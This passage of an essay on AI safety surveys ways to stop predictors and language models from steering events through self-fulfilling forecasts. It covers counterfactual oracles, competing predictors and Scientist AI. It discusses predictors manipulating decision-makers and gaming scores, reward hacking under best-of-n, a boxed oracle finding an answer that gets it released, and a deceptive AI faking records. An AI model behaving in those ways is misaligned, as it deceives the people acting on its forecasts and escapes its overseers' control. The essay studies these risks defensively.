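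Other results are mixed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that Llama models trained to get high scores from a weaker judge cheated about equally under penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The two papers used different rewards and models, so the same penalty may work well in one system and do nothing in another.

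Best-of-n has a similar trade-off. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, increased the number of drafts from 1 to 1,024 on maths and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy typically rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. With more cautious selection, accuracy didn't fall but stopped improving early. They propose adjusting the caution for each prompt, because the distribution of scores varied widely between prompts. (Unlike Kwa, they use "heavy-tailed" for prompts on which many answers score close to the maximum.) Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking when success means winning pairwise comparisons.

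These experiments show how well closeness to the base distribution protects against a faulty score. None of them selected outputs for making themselves true, but a self-fulfilment test is faulty in a similar way if harmful outputs pass it more often than harmless ones.

### Selecting again and again

A modest increase in harm becomes a large one if developers keep training a model on its own successful outputs. With pass rates of 80% and 10%, each round multiplies the odds of harm by eight:

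| Rounds of retraining | Harmful outputs | Outputs that come true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 | 80% | 66% |

The success rate hardly changes in the first round, but harmful outputs become eight times as common. When the success rate later rises sharply, harmful outputs account for most of the increase. Three rounds have the same effect as one round of KL-penalised training with β = 1/3. A penalty based on distance from the previous version would not capture the accumulated change, so developers would have to compare each version with the original base model.

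This can also happen within a single task. If a quantilizer makes ten decisions and draws each from the top half of its options, a particular sequence of ten can become 2^10 (about 1,000) times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

Researchers have studied this kind of loop as curated retraining, in which people choose the outputs they like and developers train the next model on those choices. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that people's preferences may also drift towards what the model shows them. In their setup, a user sees K candidates and picks each with probability proportional to e^(τ × reward), where τ measures how selective the user is. No output can become more than K times as common in one round. When K is large, each round multiplies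 an output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(τ × reward), as KL-penalised training does with β = 1/τ.

If developers train only on the chosen outputs, any single output can become the only thing the model produces, with users' preferences fixed on it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Their theorem guarantees it only if the output already makes up more than three quarters of what the model writes and users already favour it, so it doesn't show that a rare harmful output would take over. In the table above, harmful outputs do take over from a rare start, but only because the pass rates never change. If readers reacted differently to alarming forecasts as those became more common, the pass rates could rise or fall.

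Adding original data to every round can stop the process. Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough of it, training leads to a single stable mixture from any starting point. In the running example, the harmful share settles at 0.4% if 90% of the training data comes from the original distribution. If only half does, the harmful share settles at 43%, because almost all the harm comes from the selected half. A general bound in their paper guarantees stability only if selected outputs make up less than a sixth of the data, and less than 1% when τ is 1. Both limits are worst cases, so real systems may tolerate more.

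### Ordinary text with unusual effects

A developer who checks that outputs resemble ordinary text may miss harm that depends on what happens after publication. "Customers at two branches reported delays withdrawing cash this morning" would be an ordinary sentence in a newspaper, but it could start a bank run if the bank's depositors read it.

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 banks were in trouble, and people published warnings about 125 banks. A model that knows nothing about individual banks could use the same words to warn about a random 12.5% of them. As a collection of texts, its output would have a KL divergence of zero from the human one. But it would warn customers at about 112 sound banks instead of 45, and at only 12 or 13 troubled banks instead of 80.

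The filter's ceiling can apply to the effects of texts, such as bank runs, as well as to the texts themselves. If filtered and ordinary outputs reach the same readers in the same circumstances, the distribution of their consequences can't differ by more than the distribution of the texts does. But P(harm) then has to include the damage that ordinary outputs would do if the newspaper printed them. A developer who estimates it by reading drafts, or from results gathered when few people trusted the model, could put it far too low. And staying close to the base distribution can't help if publishing ordinary outputs is already dangerous.

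Distance between texts can also overstate the danger. Depositors might react to a forecast in rhyming verse much as they would to the same forecast in prose, even though the verse would be extremely improbable text.

Developers could try to penalise changes in the world directly. Kwa and colleagues cite a proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to compare the situations two policies lead to instead of the actions the policies take, but note that the heavy-tail problem affects KL divergence there too. For a public forecaster, this penalty would require reliably predicting how readers would react to each draft, so errors in the simulated reactions would weaken both the penalty and the filter.

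### Conditions with strange explanations

When a condition is very unlikely, the cases that satisfy it may have unusual causes. Suppose a prompt describes a forecaster who has correctly called a series of events that each had a 50% chance. One forecaster in 10,000 is a manipulator, who secretly controls the events and is always right, and the others are guessing. After five correct calls, the chance that this forecaster is a manipulator is 0.3%. After ten it is 9%, and after twenty it is 99%, because a lucky streak of twenty is about a hundred times rarer than a manipulator.

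A model that continues text about the forecaster with twenty correct calls should therefore write what a manipulator would say. The developer wanted accuracy, but asked for so much that manipulation became the most likely explanation. Conditioning has still worked correctly, because the relative odds of the remaining cases haven't changed.

Jose raises a version of this problem for simulated researchers. If a prompt describes a sufficiently improbable world, a character in it has more reason to suspect that it is a simulation, and might act on that suspicion. Even a condition that looks harmless can have side effects. For example, a developer who plants false evidence to test a simulated researcher could write that the researcher knows the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has publicly factored it. Jose notes that this belief isn't improbable, but a researcher who holds it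 wrongly can be fooled, so the model may give that researcher worse judgement about everything else.

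## Whether predictions can be made independent of their own effects

A forecast that nobody reads can't cause a bank run. If a predictor always answered as though nobody would read its answer, the reaction function would be flat and there would be one correct answer, rather than a choice among 10%, 60% and 90%. Researchers have proposed several ways to get such answers, and other methods that allow several correct answers but don't let the predictor choose among them.

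### Hiding some of the answers

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst about such a system, namely that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from the computer that confines it, and that it would find that answer. Their *counterfactual oracle* gets no reward for using it. The procedure has four steps:

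1. Someone asks a question that an automated system can check later, such as how much profit a company will make.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Usually people will see it. The software gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and only then displays the answer.
4. Occasionally the draw produces an *erasure*. Nobody ever sees the answer, and the automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

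The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer, F is the outcome, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure, when the answer can't influence F. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which no arrow leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by changing the actual world. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong adds that the method works for a plain sequence predictor with no reward function.

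For a language model, developers would update the model only on cases where its forecast was hidden. This partly fills the gap left by training on finished text, because the forecast would normally have affected the outcome in these cases, and the model learns to answer as if it had no effect.

The main drawback is that the answer describes a world different from the one its readers live in. Suppose the bank has a 20% risk of a run if no forecast appears. If the newspaper prints the oracle's forecast of 20%, the true risk becomes 15.8% under the earlier reaction function. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this gap with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error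 fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct hidden forecast is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 10.5.

This inaccuracy is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true, as the 2014 Ebola forecast may have done. It also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the oracle uses to choose its answer. Users then lose no real answers, but the oracle has to correctly model a world in which no one reads its answer.

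In the original design, training is slow. With an erasure rate of 1%, developers need about 10,000 questions to get 100 training examples, and each example leaves a user without an answer. The oracle also learns nothing useful about whether a medical treatment works unless someone tries it after an erasure.

### A second oracle

A person who doesn't get an answer will probably ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again because the oracle may foresee it. If it does, its hidden answer has to be a prediction about a world in which people read a replacement answer, which can affect the outcome. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein expect users to repeat important questions anyway, perhaps in different words.

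They also describe a version in which nobody breaks the rules. In it, OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own answer but people did see the other oracle's.

Two newspapers with such oracles would face the same problem. If the rival paper prints a 65% chance of a bank run, the correct hidden forecast for the first paper is 66%. The correct forecast for the rival then becomes 67.2%, and so on. Both oracles can be right only if they both forecast 10%, both forecast 60% or both forecast 90%. These are the same three self-fulfilling forecasts as before, even though each oracle answers the question its designers intended.

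The newspapers could prevent this by using the same random draw to hide both forecasts on the same days, and by training only on those days. The competitors would have to coordinate, and anyone else who publishes a good forecast would have to join them.

The design also needs a myopic oracle, one that cares only about the current episode. Hudson and Treutlein note that a non-myopic oracle could distort the answers people do see in order to get easier questions later. Shutting the oracle down after each answer ends the episode, but it doesn't guarantee that training produced a myopic model.

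### Worlds without predictors

A developer could condition a model on a world in which people ignore its output, instead of hiding real answers. Hubinger and colleagues considered this approach. But people rarely ignore a predictor's output, so the model may give more probability to unusual explanations, such as a deceptive AI having taken control.

They prefer a condition that has an ordinary explanation. People would commit in advance to ignore the prediction if a random number generator gave a certain result, and the developer would condition the model on that result. The model would have evidence that people really do make such commitments, and a deceptive AI could not control a truly random number. But the developer can give the model only a report that the number was random, and the model may assign some probability to an AI having faked the report or tampered with the generator.

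How much this matters depends on the odds. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance that a hidden AI already controls events and would fake any condition the developer chose:

| Condition | Its chance without a hidden AI | Chance of a hidden AI if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss tells people to ignore the prediction | 50% | 0.2% |
| A disaster stops chip production | 5% | 2% |
| A one-in-1,000 draw tells people to ignore the prediction | 0.1% | 50% |

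A common result, such as a coin landing heads, is therefore much safer to condition on than a rare one. But the chance of a hidden AI never falls below the original 0.1%, because an AI that can fake anything would also fake evidence that it doesn't exist. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this minimum could already be high by the time anyone builds a predictor this capable.

Even if a model ignores one predictor, other predictors may be predicting that predictor's output and publishing the results. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the model should predict worlds with no powerful AI. They suggest conditioning it on events that would slow AI development, such as a solar flare, an AI winter or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive.

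The further the imagined world is from the real one, the less its predictions apply to real decisions. For example, Hudson and Treutlein say a world without AI might still produce useful alignment research but wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It is also unclear which predictors to remove, since stock-trading programs and human analysts also make predictions that move markets. If only the oracle is missing, people in the imagined world have a reason to build one. Developers also can't score predictions about a world without predictors, because it never produces outcomes, whereas they can score an erased answer against a real outcome.

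### Predicting only the past

A model can't influence events that have already happened. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to use this.

Developers could end the training data at some date and ask the model only about the period between that date and its creation. The model wouldn't know what happened in that period, so its answers would be real predictions. This limits the questions developers can ask and requires them to give up recent data. They could reduce the second problem by collecting a very large dataset now and continuing to train on it for years.

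Alternatively, developers could train a model on all the data and then ask it about a past that differs from the real one. For example, they could ask a model with data up to 2022 to continue from a nuclear war in 2020. This would let it simulate long stretches of research in a world without advanced AI. But its training data show that no such war happened, so the model might treat the prompt as fiction, or as evidence that a deceptive AI has tampered with the records. Hubinger and colleagues call the approach very promising if the model generalises well, and dangerous if nobody understands how the model interprets such a prompt.

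In both versions, the model's own existence is evidence about how history turned out. The model might make every imagined past lead to its own creation, in which case it would again be predicting a world that contains itself. It might also reason that similar models exist in the imagined world and will give similar answers. It also has to recognize that it isn't living in the past, or it could wrongly conclude that its answers will affect the events it is predicting.

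The larger problem for the newspaper is that its readers want to know about next week. Predicting the past could help with research that doesn't depend on current events, but not with the forecasts most likely to affect their own outcomes.

### Ignoring the connection

A predictor could also describe the real world, including the people who will read its forecast, without considering that its choice of forecast determines what they read. Hudson and Treutlein call such a predictor *consequence-blind*. It ignores every way its answer could affect the outcome, including through readers, other AIs and copies that reason the same way.

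They distinguish consequence-blindness from predicting an imaginary world. A person arguing about whether Harry Potter could beat Superman is discussing fiction, but may choose an answer to impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle could predict a world without itself and still choose its answer for its effect on the real world. In their view, a counterfactual oracle is safe exactly to the extent that it is also consequence-blind.

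Consequence-blindness alone doesn't determine what the predictor should assume about the published forecast. If the predictor accurately models the system that produces the forecast, the recursion can still lead it to a fixed point, though not one it selected for its score.

Hudson and Treutlein suggest stopping the recursion by replacing the model's own output, wherever it appears in the predicted world, with something fixed. This could be a prior over its possible outputs or the forecast of a simpler predictor. In the bank example, the model would answer f(r), where r is the replacement forecast:

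| Replacement forecast | The model's answer | True chance after the newspaper prints that answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| 65% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

Each replacement now has one correct answer, so the predictor has nothing to select. The errors in these examples are also modest. But whoever picks the replacement has considerable influence over what the newspaper prints. They can get either self-fulfilling forecast by choosing 10% or 90%, and the model's output will confirm that it is accurate. Hudson and Treutlein warn against letting the oracle control this choice. A developer who controls it needs a basis for the number, such as the average forecast by human analysts.

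The strongest objection is that nobody knows how to train a consequence-blind model. Training on finished text could produce one, but it could also produce models that are not consequence-blind. Hubinger and colleagues add that a prediction can affect its outcome in so many ways that even defining the property is hard. A developer could try to remove the model's knowledge that it exists and that people read its answers, but the model might infer this from something as general as the fact that machines can make predictions.

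Hudson and Treutlein give one reason for optimism about a weaker property, honest reporting. Both an honest model and one that maximises its score have to calculate their estimates, but the score-maximising model also has to work out what to report. Both give the same answers on past data, so training may favour the honest model because it is simpler.

### Training models in order

Treutlein suggests stopping the recursion in the training data when models learn from one another's text. Developers would put models into ordered groups. Group 0 would train only on human text, and each later group only on text from people and earlier groups, so no model would train on text by its own copies.

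In the earlier example, people wrote "yes" 60% of the time, copies of the model wrote half the training text, and a model that relied on those copies could gain by predicting 82%. With ordered groups, group 0 learns the 60% rate from text written by people. Group 1 then trains on text in which the share of "yes" is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 60%. Group 1 gains nothing by exaggerating, because group 0 wrote its part before group 1 existed and had no copies to coordinate with. This requires each model to have accurate information about its place in the order.

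Ordering the groups gives each one a definite target, but that target can still depend on the first group's forecast. Suppose each group forecasts the probability of a bank run, depositors read the forecast, and the next group learns from what the depositors did. Later forecasts then approach 10% if group 0's forecast is below 60%, and 90% if it is above. The human forecasters in group 0 would have unknowingly chosen between a calm outcome and a run.

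The ordering requires a reliable record of who wrote every training document. Developers can keep one for their own models, but much of the web now contains unlabelled text from many companies' models. New human text is also a problem, because the people writing it may have read a model's answer first. The ordering also applies only to training data. Readers can still act on the forecast of a model in any group, and if the model reasons about those readers, it has the same choice as before.

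### Making predictors compete

Hudson takes a different approach and lets predictions influence decisions, but arranges the scores so that predictors gain nothing from the influence. The decision-maker asks at least two predictors what would happen under each available action, chooses an action, and scores the predictions for that action once the outcome is known. With two predictors, each one's score is

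its own accuracy score − the other predictor's accuracy score.

Each predictor's final score is its own score minus its rival's or, with more than two predictors, minus the average score of the others. These final scores always add up to zero. If a predictor steers the decision towards an outcome that is easy to predict, its rival's forecast becomes easier by the same amount, so the advantage cancels out. The same kind of cancellation occurs when developers compare several forecasts of one shared outcome during reinforcement learning.

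In the earlier example, a single expert gained by giving a plan with a 50% chance of success only 20%, so that the decision-maker took one with a 25% chance. Now suppose there are two predictors, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each plan:

| What they report | Plan chosen | Expected score of predictor 1 | Expected score of predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Better | 0 | 0 |
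| Both say 20% for the better plan | Worse | 0 | 0 |
| Only predictor 2 says 20% for the better plan | Better | +0.223 | −0.223 |
| Only predictor 2 says 60% for the worse plan | Worse | +0.253 | −0.253 |

If both predictors tell the original lie, neither gains, and either could do better by telling the truth. A predictor that lies alone loses points. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the decision-maker takes the action they prefer and both predictors are honest about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so such a rule is unlikely to arise by accident. Predictors have less reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes, although a rival can exploit a large enough error. The method also works when there are many actions. By repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, a decision-maker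 can find the best of 1,000 in about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Ordinary training produced the best accuracy on whichever action the decision-maker took, because the models steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. But accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that models had already learned. It did this faster than training in which models had no influence on the decision, provided that the two competing predictions came from slightly different versions of the model.

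The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information, and the last row of the table shows what can happen when they don't. Suppose predictor 2 sincerely believes the worse plan has a 60% chance. The decision-maker still takes that plan. Predictor 1 knows it is worse but can't prevent the choice, and gains from it. In the experiments, competing predictions differed somewhat without causing dishonesty, but Hudson leaves the general case open and has shown the method only in this toy setting.

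The method also needs someone who makes the decision. Thousands of depositors each decide for themselves, so the newspaper would have to treat its choice of what to print as the action. It could ask two competing predictors for the chance of a run if it prints each possible number. Honest answers would give it the whole reaction function. If it only wanted the fewest runs, it would print about 1%, even though the true chance would then be 8.1%. To stay honest with its readers, it could consider only forecasts that match the chance of a run they produce, and it would have to choose among 10%, 60% and 90% itself.

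### Training that ignores consequences

In Scientist AI, a design led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one part makes predictions and separate code decides what to do with them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe how to train the predictor so that it does not favour answers because of their effects.

The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Software first rewrites each document to record who claimed what, and only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count directly as facts. The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from combining a starting distribution with that dataset. Developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of using it. This rules out most reinforcement learning on outcomes in the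 world. Developers also may not compare *checkpoints*, the versions saved during training, by the errors they make after release, and must choose among them using only the fixed dataset.

The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own predictions. It has to answer questions such as "How likely is a bank run if the newspaper prints 60%?" by treating the printed number as an intervention, not as evidence about the bank. Lu and Bengio (2026) write in *AI Safety* that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing the change doesn't improve its training score.

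Outcomes that follow a release may enter a larger dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations. This keeps the predictor up to date but allows some feedback. A series of such predictors could drift towards 10% or 90%, as ordered groups can, though none of them would learn to exaggerate for a better score. The rule also covers only what happens within a training run. If a company replaced one design with another because the second had a better record with customers, it would again be selecting for the consequences of predictions.

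Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement. If two futures are equally likely under the starting distribution and one is a relabelling of the other, training must treat them alike. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance of an upward step between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the number to +10 by announcing 75% whenever it is below +10 and 25% whenever it is above. The symmetry requirement rules this out, because a predictor that announces 75% at +5 must announce 25% at −5, which pushes the number away from +10.

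But a predictor can satisfy the symmetry and still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. In the bank example, survival and failure aren't mirror images, so the symmetry might not restrain a predictor at all, and the ban on rewarding consequences would have to restrain it instead.

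### What the safety theorem assumes

The requirement removes a reason for training to find a dangerous predictor, but training could still find one by accident. The paper's main theorem limits this chance:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into groups with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

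If we assume that C exists, the proof takes a few lines. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either directly. The argument for a small R is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. The paper gives the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages for safety. To harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous messages for each of them. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and errors with a common cause would be far more likely to occur together. For example, a predictor that had learned to underestimate one kind of harm might make all 10,000.

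The argument for a small C is that nothing in training pushes models towards becoming the dangerous predictors. This is plausible if developers follow the rule strictly, but it rests on reasoning about what training is likely to do rather than on measurement.

The theorem also doesn't cover several ways a forecast could do damage. It covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones, whereas a single accurate forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing could ruin it. It doesn't cover mistakes due to limited data or computing power, misuse, or interactions between predictors. Such interactions are how fixed points returned for counterfactual oracles. The theorem also measures danger by the probabilities the ideal predictor would give, so it can classify a harmful predictor as safe if the dataset lacks the information needed to recognise the hazard.

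Developers would also have to build the software that sorts claims from facts, for which the paper gives requirements but no algorithm. They could start from an existing language model only in experiments, because such models have already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor need not be less capable than ordinary models, but they haven't tested this.

### Who chooses among the fixed points

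Even with a perfectly disinterested predictor, there can be several forecasts that would each come true if published. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes that the surrounding code query the predictor for the chance of a run given each forecast the newspaper might print, and keep the forecasts that match the predictor's answer. The code then chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Acceptable criteria include how closely a forecast matches its result and the predictor's estimate of how likely the forecast is to cause a specified harm. If no forecast matches, the code can pick the one with the smallest error.

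A guardrail can also withhold a forecast that would raise the risk of harm too much compared with saying nothing. It measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the harm is a bank run, and the risk is 20% with no forecast:

| Forecast | Change in the log-odds of a run | Result if the limit is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.81 | The newspaper may print it |
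| 60% | +1.79 | The guardrail withholds it |
| 90% | +3.58 | The guardrail withholds it |

The newspaper prints 10%, the forecast is accurate, and the bank probably survives. This is better than leaving the choice to a predictor that optimizes for a high score. The code can't choose 97.3%, because that forecast doesn't match the chance it produces. Anyone who can read the criteria can see why the code chose 10%, and the code's choice doesn't train the predictor to pursue any goal.

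However, whoever writes the criteria still has to decide which predictions should be selected. Suppose the bank is insolvent and will lose more of its customers' money the longer it stays open. A rule against bank runs would still select the 10% forecast, and depositors would stay. The forecast would be accurate about the run but would help cause larger losses later. A regulator, the bank's owners and its depositors might each want a different rule. Bengio and colleagues leave it to people to define harm, which they call a very difficult question. They also say that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that the definition doesn't have to be perfect here, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not what the predictor learns.

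That reply is strongest when the code only picks among a few accurate forecasts or withholds one, and it weakens as the code makes more choices. A system that selects thousands of forecasts a day to bring about preferred outcomes is steering events, even if every forecast is honest. Hubinger and colleagues objected that choosing predictions for their results amounts to building an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be one, but they claim that its goals will be in code that people can read.

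An audit of that code also depends on the predictor's estimates of how people will react. If those estimates are wrong, the code may apply a sensible rule to forecasts that wouldn't come true. The rule can also change how people react. Depositors who learn that the newspaper always prints the calmest accurate number may put less trust in a forecast of 10%, which may then no longer be accurate.
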